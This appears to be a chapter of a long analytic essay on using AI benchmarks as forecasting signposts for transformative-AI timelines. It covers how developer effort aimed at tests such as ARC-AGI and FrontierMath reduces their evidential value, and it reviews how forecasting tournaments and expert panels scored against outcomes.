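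If the test disappears, a forecaster who had promised to change a timeline after a Yes or a No gets neither answer. Leaving the timeline unchanged, as the signpost drafted earlier specifies, is correct only if the test is equally likely to disappear whether or not transformative AI is coming. The Loebner Prize probably met that condition, because it ended while its best programs were still poor. SWE-bench Verified probably didn't, since OpenAI abandoned it partly because models had learned its problems and the remaining failures were often caused by flaws in the test. Both are more likely when AI is advancing quickly.

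Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2040 a 40% chance. A benchmark has a 40% chance of being abandoned before its question resolves if transformative AI is coming by then, and a 20% chance otherwise. Its withdrawal alone should raise the forecast:

0.4 × 0.4 / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.57

The forecaster should therefore publish a third number for the case where there is no answer. A benchmark that its owners retire because models have beaten it is evidence of progress, while one that closes because a sponsor died is almost no evidence either way. The promise can give a separate number for each case, and the criteria can name who decides which one applies.

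## Announced challenges that developers then aim at

A benchmark with sound questions and honest scores can still lose much of its value as a signpost once AI developers decide to beat it. Publishing a milestone gives researchers a target, and the money and effort that follow make success more likely whether or not AI in general is advancing quickly. The computer scientist Anthony Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, notes that announcing a competition is usually enough to draw in many of the people who work on the problem, partly for prestige and career reasons. He also warns that competitions can narrow a field's attention to problems that are easy to score.

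Developers can start working on an announced challenge within days. When a group of mathematicians announced First Proof, a set of ten research problems for AI, an OpenAI researcher spent the weekend trying them on a model that was still in training, which solved two. As training went on, the model solved at least three more, by OpenAI's estimate.

### How effort changes the likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2040 a 40% chance and chooses a new test as a signpost. Call a future in which transformative AI arrives by then a fast world, and any other future a slow world. If no developer aims at the test, an AI has a 50% chance of passing it by the deadline in a fast world and a 10% chance in a slow one, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 5. If developers aim at the test, the chances rise to 90% and 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.5. The ratio falls because their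 effort makes a pass six times as likely in a slow world but less than twice as likely in a fast one, where the chance was already 50%.

A forecaster writing in advance doesn't know whether developers will make the effort. If there is a 70% chance that they will, in either world, the chances of a pass are

Fast world: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

Slow world: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

and the effort-adjusted likelihood ratio is 0.78/0.45, or about 1.7.

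| Special effort | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Forecast after a pass | Forecast after a failure | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 77% | 27% | 15% |
| Certain | 1.5 | 50% | 14% | 9% |
| 70% likely, and nobody finds out | 1.7 | 54% | 21% | 8% |

When developers work hard to pass a test, a pass is less informative but a failure is more informative, because AI is less likely to fail a test that developers have aimed at than one they have ignored. A famous challenge can therefore still be a useful signpost for someone who thinks AI will fail it. If the forecaster could always find out whether developers had aimed at the test, the test would remove nearly 11% of the uncertainty on average instead of 8%.

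The direction of the effect is easier to establish than its size. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) conclude that prizes can attract private capital and that prestige is a stronger incentive than money. They found little empirical evidence of how much prizes increase innovation, so anyone who adjusts a forecast for the extra effort a challenge attracts has to guess the size of the adjustment.

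### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than skills its developers can prepare in advance.

A competition in 2020 offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks. In 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, offered more than $1 million, with a target of 85%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes the prize's aim as inspiring new ideas and driving open progress towards AGI, so the foundation was paying people to speed up the progress it measured. During that year the best score on the private tasks rose from 33% to 55.5%.

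| Version | Released | Early result | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% in the 2020 competition | 55.5% in 2024, 98.5% in September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% in May 2025 | 24% in the 2025 competition, 95% in September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% at release | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the set-up |

The September 2026 results are all for GPT-6 Astra, and those for the first two versions come from OpenAI's own table. Competition entries ran under tight compute limits, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of large commercial models.

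The second version of ARC-AGI kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that systems that had done well on the first version initially did poorly on the second. OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first and 3% on the second, and the system that had won the 2024 prize fell from 56% to 2.5%. Some of that drop must be due to harder tasks, since people take about 30 seconds on a typical task from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

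The foundation came to believe that developers had in effect trained leading models for both versions, by accident or on purpose. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the third version, describes how a developer could do this without seeing any private tasks. A model generates puzzles similar to the public ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model is trained on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times covers so many possible puzzles that few private tasks are really new to the model. The paper's evidence is a passage of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3, which used the standard ARC colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. This shows that Gemini 3's training data included ARC material, but not how much that material raised its score.

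Each version lasted less time than the one before. Faster progress in AI would explain this, but so would greater effort by developers, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell the two apart. The prize money probably explains little of the recent gains, because winners must publish their code, and most of the progress since 2025 came from companies' proprietary models. Prestige is a more likely motive for those companies.

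### One model, two set-ups

The third version replaced the puzzles with simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. A player's score on each level depends on how many moves it needs compared with a typical successful person:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

An AI that takes ten times as many moves as the person gets 1% for that level. A cap limits how much an AI can gain by outperforming people.

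The foundation also tried to make the games hard to train for. It published only 25, which are easier than the rest and leave out many of the private games' features. It kept 55 for testing companies' models and another 55 for the competition. The second version had about ten public tasks for every private one.

Early results suggested that specialised effort could raise scores without much general ability. A small neural network that learned which moves would change the screen won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%. Months later, the best general model scored 0.5% on the full version, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the preview had only three hidden games. Researchers also built harnesses, the software that controls what a model remembers and which tools it can use. A harness from Duke University raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one game,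 but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation decided not to use harnesses for its official leaderboard and gave every model the same short prompt.

In July, OpenAI objected that this set-up understated what its models could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI changed the software to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that the changed set-up was a fairer test because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use both settings.

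The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the 55 games it reserves for company models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard set-up, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. With OpenAI's own context management, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The 96.7% score came with reasoning effort set to none.

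OpenAI and ARC Prize agree on the figures but draw different conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" the test, and says in a footnote that the two changed settings do not specifically target it. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that the real world lacks. The foundation had expected people to keep learning the games in fewer moves than AI, and was surprised that Astra, with OpenAI's context management, needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

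Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. On the standard set-up, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That rise is still enormous, and OpenAI's context settings can't explain it because neither score used them.

Special training might explain some of it. OpenAI's footnote covers the settings but not what the model practised on, and the company had clearly been studying the games in July. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example had defined a pass as 60% on the standard set-up. Astra's result would raise the forecast from 40% to 77% if nobody had aimed at the test, but only to 50% if OpenAI had. A forecaster who couldn't tell would raise it to 54%.

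The two set-ups would also have made a question written in April about "the highest score on the official leaderboard" ambiguous. The policy at that time excluded harnesses, but after testing Astra, the foundation began listing results from both set-ups, so the same words could refer to 62.7% or 99.9%.

### FrontierMath and the AIMO Prize

A developer can also be involved in a test from the start. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write FrontierMath, the mathematics test that Epoch AI later corrected. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the arrangement. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 main problems. It can see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role and did not have that permission when it announced the test in November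 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement.

According to the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, OpenAI and Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the FrontierMath material. One commenter urged Epoch AI to get this in writing and offered an even-odds bet that OpenAI would refuse.

The held-out problems allow a rough check on whether access helped. In the hardest tier, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them held out. That is 25% of the problems OpenAI couldn't see and 11% of those it could. The difference may be chance with so few problems, but cheating would produce the opposite pattern.

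Later scores support the same conclusion, that access to the private problems can't account for most of the progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has 41 private problems, so Astra's 97.6% means it missed one. In OpenAI's table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8%, or 36 of the 41, although OpenAI is the only developer with access to any of the private problems. Neither check rules out the broader effect, though, because every company knew FrontierMath was a prominent target and could train its models harder on advanced mathematics.

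*Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a thread on the Lean forum, reports that the AIMO Prize's third progress contest offered $270,000 for first place but about $1.59 million for solving 47 of 50 problems. By 1 December 2025 an entry had solved 38. Because the 47th problem was worth far more than the 46th, a forecaster should expect entrants to work especially hard to reach that threshold. A rise from 38 to 47 would therefore be weaker evidence of general AI progress than it might seem.

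### Good prizes and good signposts

The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber has proposed five principles for inducement prizes, which reward people for solving an important problem. Cohn summarises the principles, and the table applies them to the ARC Prize.

| Principle | Meaning | The ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Occasionality | Pay only when someone has earned it, not automatically every year | The grand prize went unclaimed in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 the best team on the second version will get it whatever its score |
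| Flexibility | Follow the spirit of the rules over the letter | The leaderboard discounts systems built for the test, but the 85% target was a fixed number |
| Transparency | Let the public inspect and repeat the result | Winners publish their code, but the test tasks stay private |
| Absoluteness | Set a standard to reach, not just rivals to beat | The 85% target did this, and the guaranteed payment in 2026 does not |
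| Reasonableness | Aim beyond current AI, but not impossibly far | The best score was 33% early in the 2024 contest, and company models have since passed 85% |

Shieber explained the reasonableness principle to Science (2015) by comparing an overambitious contest to offering a prize for space flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. He thought the full Turing test failed this principle, and that nobody could yet design a prize for general AI that met all five.

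Absolute standards and public results are as useful for signposts as for prizes. But Shieber's principles are meant to encourage progress, so an ideal prize would attract a huge effort, which lowers the likelihood ratio of a success. Flexibility conflicts more directly with the purpose of a signpost. A prize committee that follows the spirit of its rules can refuse to reward a trick, but forecasters need to know the rules before they commit themselves. A signpost based on a prize should therefore refer to a score under fixed conditions, not to the committee's decision to pay.

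Shieber also wants "headroom", meaning a target high enough that only a system with human-level ability could reach it. The Winograd schemas, the ambiguous sentences in the "weakly general AI" question, turned out to have too little. In a 2016 competition, no program did well enough in a simpler first round to attempt them. Within about four years, language models scored around 90%, largely by exploiting statistical patterns that the test's designers had hoped to make useless.

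### Why a targeted milestone can still be informative

Developers' decision to invest in passing a test can itself be evidence about timelines, because they know more than outsiders about what their next models can do and may go after a test when it begins to look beatable. Suppose developers have an 80% chance of aiming at the test in a fast world and a 40% chance in a slow one. The chances of a pass become 82% and 30%, and the ratio between them rises from 1.7 to 2.7. News of the investment would double the odds of a fast world before anyone saw a score. This argument is weaker when companies have enough money, or want publicity enough, to go after any well-known test.

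A pass by a general-purpose model that nobody prepared for the test keeps the full ratio of 5. This is the strongest result a public challenge can produce, and the foundation's leaderboard policy is meant to isolate such passes. They are hard to confirm because outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. In June 2026, the AIMO Prize announced a contest that accepts only three families of fully open models, whose developers publish the training data as well as the models. Anyone can search that data for problems similar to those in the contest, but the most capable models can't take part.

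Public targets also make it easier to check claims about AI. The foundation tested nearly 500 people to measure how well humans play its games, and it published Astra's scores and costs for every level of reasoning effort on both set-ups. Without an outside test, forecasters would have had only OpenAI's account of how well its model learns unfamiliar tasks. This makes public targets worth using even though their results are somewhat weaker evidence, provided that forecasters allow for that.

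### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Memorising the answers | Training on large numbers of similar tasks |
| Fresh problems every year | Training on past leaks | Preparing for the type of problem, and difficulty that varies by year |
| A milestone that the forecaster keeps secret | Effort aimed at that milestone | Effort aimed at the same skill for other reasons |
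| A likelihood ratio that allows for effort | Updating too far after a pass | Guesswork about how much effort developers made |

Private tests are most useful when they differ in kind from the public examples, as the private ARC-AGI-3 games do. If the private tasks are of the same kind, a developer can prepare for them by producing many imitations of the public ones.

Testing a model on new problems can show how much of its score depends on old material. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had already seen the historical flaws in the test, so it built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version. Part of the gap may be because the recent flaws are harder to exploit, but a forecaster who had seen only the 100% score would have overestimated the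 model.

First Proof used fresh problems for its second batch in June 2026, and this time the organisers ran the test. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) describes ten problems that arose in the contributors' own research, and links to the AI systems' solutions and the referees' reports. The best system solved six (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Ten problems give only a rough measurement, because a model with a 60% chance of solving each one would solve four or fewer, or eight or more, in a third of such batches. Comparisons between years are even less certain if the difficulty of the problems also changes.

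A forecaster can keep a signpost secret by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the text now and revealing the text after the deadline. Secrecy would preserve the ratio of 5 if developers had no other reason to work on the skill. But until the reveal, nobody else can forecast on the signpost, point out loopholes or appoint a neutral judge. The forecaster would also have to announce the number of secret signposts at the start and reveal all of them on a fixed date, because otherwise they could file twenty and reveal only the three that turned out well. Most personal signposts are too obscure for developers to aim at, so secrecy is worth the trouble mainly for forecasters whom AI companies read. Other forecasters can more easily protect their signposts by not basing them on a famous benchmark.

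When a famous benchmark is the best test available, the forecaster can commit in advance to one update if a model passes after its developer trained or adapted it for the test, a larger update if a model passes without such preparation, and a third if nobody can find out which happened. The criteria should say what counts as preparation, such as training on tasks made to resemble the test or using software written for it, and who decides. They should also cover general settings such as the two that OpenAI changed, because a developer can adopt a setting to improve a particular score and still truthfully describe it as general-purpose.

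## How forecasts on AI signposts have turned out

A signpost claims that an event has a certain probability, P(c), and that the event would change the timeline forecast by a stated amount. Anyone can score the first claim at the deadline, but the second can't be scored until the ultimate question resolves. The research-judgement signpost drafted earlier gives Yes a 36% chance, and its author will know by spring 2029 how that forecast did. The promised move to 67% after a Yes can't be scored until transformative AI arrives or 2040 passes. Even then, one outcome couldn't show whether 67% was a better number than 55%, and the promised update for the branch that didn't happen could never be scored.

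The record so far therefore covers only the first claim, though researchers have long hoped that it would also help with the second. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, notes that respondents expected many milestones within ten years. The results would then give some evidence of which experts were reliable.

### The 2022 tournament

Early forecasters badly underestimated AI's test scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. Professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH, the competition problems used in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, to reach 12.7% by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the actual score was far higher. Forecasters were too low again in a second contest, for 2023, but Steinhardt's own forecasts were close. The MATH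 result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell at the 66th.

A much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts, who refined their forecasts in teams and, according to Hadshar, could win prizes for good explanations. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to do:

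| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Measured like the credit in Christiano's bet, the gold medal result favored the experts over the superforecasters by 1.9 bits. The four results are not four separate mistakes by the superforecasters, because one general improvement in language models could have produced all of them. If the results were independent, the chance of all four, based on the superforecasters' forecasts, would be about one in 32,000. With a shared cause, it could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave to the least likely of the four.

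Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such formulas tend to predict well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there was no evidence that even the median beat trend extrapolation.

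The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So a general habit of underestimating new technology can't explain why they underestimated AI progress.

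The institute also found that the tournament's accurate short-range forecasters didn't share a view of the long run. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. Those estimates concerned catastrophe by 2100, so the result doesn't settle whether accurate forecasters expect AGI sooner.

For questions beyond 2030, the organisers couldn't reward accuracy, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. The superforecasters did better at this, mostly because they were better at predicting one another. They also tended to be more sceptical of fast progress, and were then less accurate than the experts on all four AI outcomes. This is one reason to doubt that agreement among good forecasters can replace checking forecasts against outcomes.

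### Forecasts for 2025 from people who expected fast progress

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from a very different group, 421 people whom the AI Digest had recruited through its newsletter and X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

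The respondents' median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, which tests research engineering. They were 13 percentage points too low on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking. Several respondents had expected companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

The forecasters overshot on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the best score was 80.9%. Some had expected a high score because companies were working hard on this test. Epoch AI thought the arguments for a high score were sound and doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, but OpenAI's later audit makes it more plausible that they had. In Epoch AI's own runs, all the models together had solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to outdo all of them combined to score 88%.

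Forecasts for FrontierMath were higher after a surprising result. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the best score from 2% to around 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterward. These errors offset each other, so the overall median of 40% was closer to the eventual result of 40.7% than either group's median was. The later respondents had also reacted to OpenAI's own figure, whereas Epoch AI's highest measurement of o3 was 18.7%.

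Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But people can expect high scores and still have long timelines if they doubt, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that the tests reflect real work. Epoch AI gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, as an example. In the survey, the respondents with later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39), so a year of benchmark results gave almost no reason to trust one group's timelines over the other's.

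The largest miss was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The more optimistic respondents tripled the baseline. Tripling the true figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated baseline accounts for less than a quarter of the shortfall. Respondents were also overconfident on this question. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the answer, compared with 70–87% on the five tests.

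### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

Murphy and colleagues report that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the recurring survey behind the forecast on Millennium Prize Problems, has 339 experts. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project, so most of the survey's questions are still open.

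One short-range forecast proved too low almost immediately. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

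The 33% is five solutions out of only 15 problems, so it is weak evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five about one time in six, and the record is the best of several models' scores, which makes a lucky result more likely. According to a note under the post, earlier models had each solved one problem, and three in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The experts' forecasts were still too low, since later results can raise the final figure but can't reduce it below 33%.

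In spring 2026, the median expert forecast that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which soon looked low too. METR's figure in May, 3 hours and 6 minutes, was still below the forecast, but most of the predicted increase from 1.5 hours at the survey's launch had already happened, with more than seven months left in the year.

The panel's longer-range forecast is harder to understand because it implies a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means doubling about every seven months. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon only in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Getting from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the experts' two medians imply that each doubling after 2026 will take well over two years. Experts may have had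 reasons to expect this slowdown, or they may have answered the first question from the trend and the second from a general sense of how far away 2030 was.

In an October scorecard, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panel member Todd (2026) recalls forecasting a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd puts the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 at 53%, well above the institute's figure of 33%. The two figures may come from different sets of problems, which would matter a lot when scoring the 2026 forecast.

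In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after that survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order didn't count because both models had already been released.

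### The forecasts and their outcomes

In this table, the Olympiad forecasts come from the 2022 tournament, those made around January 2025 come from the AI Digest survey, and those made from November 2025 onwards come from the expert panel.

| Signpost | Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome | Was the resolution clean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Yes, July 2025 | Yes here, though some markets had stricter rules |
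| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Partly, since the result covers five of seven tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Yes, but OpenAI later found faulty problems |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 62% | 82% | Yes |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | No, because most tasks changed during the year |
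| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Mostly, though the baseline and result had different testers |
| OpenAI raises its biological and chemical risk level to "high" | Around January 2025 | 30% | Yes | Yes, by OpenAI's own rating |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to "high" | Around January 2025 | 40% | No answer | No, because OpenAI dropped the category |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Yes |
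| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | Around January 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Roughly, since the figure depends on the months averaged |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section, 2026 | November–December 2025 | 14% | At least 33% | The minimum is settled, but the problems change |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Open at that date |
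| A major government restricts a first release by 2030 | May–June 2026 | 50% | A near miss in June 2026 | Open |

### Whether tests fall faster than the world changes

In most of the large misses on tests, AI did better than forecasters expected. But the size of the error depended heavily on who was forecasting. At the start of 2025, people recruited through an AI newsletter predicted that year's FrontierMath score nearly correctly. Months later, a panel member more optimistic than most of the panel still expected a lower score for the end of 2026.

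Todd gives two reasons he forecast too little progress. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he aimed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The second mistake matters for signposts because a forecaster can expect the right amount of progress but translate it into the wrong score. That forecaster has learned about the test and needn't change their timeline.

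Some real-world measures rose faster than forecasters expected, and others did not. Revenue exceeded forecasts by more than the results on any test in the AI Digest survey, and it has continued to exceed them. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Public concern about technology rose much less than forecasters expected. Most forecasters predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd sees none.

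Companies and individuals bought AI faster than most forecasters predicted, while effects that depend on whole economies or on public opinion were small. The results therefore don't divide simply into fast progress on tests and slow real-world effects. Narayanan and Kapoor would broadly expect this pattern, although they might not have expected so much revenue. It is also compatible with *AI 2027*, in which the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year by then.

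### Which milestones get into the record

Questions like "when will AI do this?" resolve as soon as the event happens, but stay open if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster lists 20 milestones and gives each a 20% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, about four milestones will have happened by the end of 2026. A list of settled milestones would then show about four that arrived years before the forecaster's median date and none that arrived late.

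Questions about a value on a fixed date avoid this problem because they resolve whatever happens. Most of the AI Digest questions were of this kind, so their much smaller bias is more persuasive than a list of milestones that were reached early. The comparison isn't perfect, since the respondents were also unusually optimistic about AI.

Selecting bold predictions gives the opposite result. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had succeeded. The failures included forecasts that AI would write 90% of code, make radiologists obsolete and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. People remember such predictions partly because they were extreme. Todd, who considers much the same kind of speaker, concludes that AI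 company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Both assessments can be right, because a prediction that comes true a year late still misses its deadline.

### What a beaten forecast should do to a timeline

When AI passes a test sooner than expected, AI may be progressing faster than the forecaster thought, in which case the timeline should shorten. The test may also have been a weak signpost because it was easier than it looked or closer to what developers were already training for. A forecaster can attribute part of the surprise to each explanation.

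Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI by 2040 a 40% chance overall, made up of 67% if AI is progressing unusually fast and 37% if it isn't. Before the test, they also hold these views:

| Situation | Chance before | Chance of a pass | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is progressing unusually fast | 10% | 40% | 28% |
| The test is easier than it looks | 20% | 40% | 57% |
| Neither | 70% | 3% | 15% |

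If an AI passes the test, the most likely explanation is that the test was easy. But the pass is still evidence of unusually fast progress. It nearly triples the chance of such progress and raises the forecast of transformative AI from 40% to 46%.

Different evidence can help separate the explanations. An easy mathematics test gives no reason to expect AI companies' revenue to be twice what was predicted. If the forecaster gives that revenue result a 40% chance when progress is unusually fast and a 15% chance otherwise, seeing it in addition to the test result would raise the forecast to 52%. Companies can also increase revenue by selling existing models more successfully, so the real difference between the two probabilities may be smaller.

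A result that matches the trend can lengthen a timeline too. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports a longer timeline after steady progress in 2025, because the author had thought much faster progress quite plausible and it didn't happen. The author also sees a reasonable case that steady progress should make full automation of AI research by 2033 more likely, because it makes the trend easier to trust, but gives that argument less weight.

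### A milestone that forecasters discounted in advance

The panel came closest to addressing both halves of a signpost with ForecastBench, a test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many people who gave early dates said the result wouldn't mean much. Their reasons were that the human forecasts dated from 2024, many questions favoured systems that could process a lot of data, and with new entries every two weeks one might eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it had a reason to emphasise these doubts, but the respondents had expressed them before the result.

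In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had caught up with superforecasters. The institute cautioned that its results fitted parity better than superiority, so the panel's milestone may not have been reached. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, soon raised the kind of objection that respondents had predicted. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten the market prices they were given. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, and others came second and fifth. This answers one of the objections, because the contest doesn't depend on a human baseline from 2024.

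The respondents who discounted the milestone had therefore made a useful judgment about its bearing on AI progress. Because they didn't express that judgment as a probability, nobody can check whether they have since changed their forecasts too much or too little.

### Whether the panel's AGI dates moved

We can't tell whether experts brought their AGI dates forward after AI beat their short-range forecasts. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast for when a majority of a panel would agree that AGI exists was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute's results include no earlier answers to the same question.

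The nearest substitute is a question about how important AI will be by 2040, which the panel answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. Participants rated AI on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one point, while 15% raised it by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

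The panel's averages moved slightly in the direction that the beaten forecasts would suggest, but the panel hadn't said beforehand how much any result should move them. A small change could be right for people who thought the tests unimportant, or it could mean that they were slow to learn from the results.

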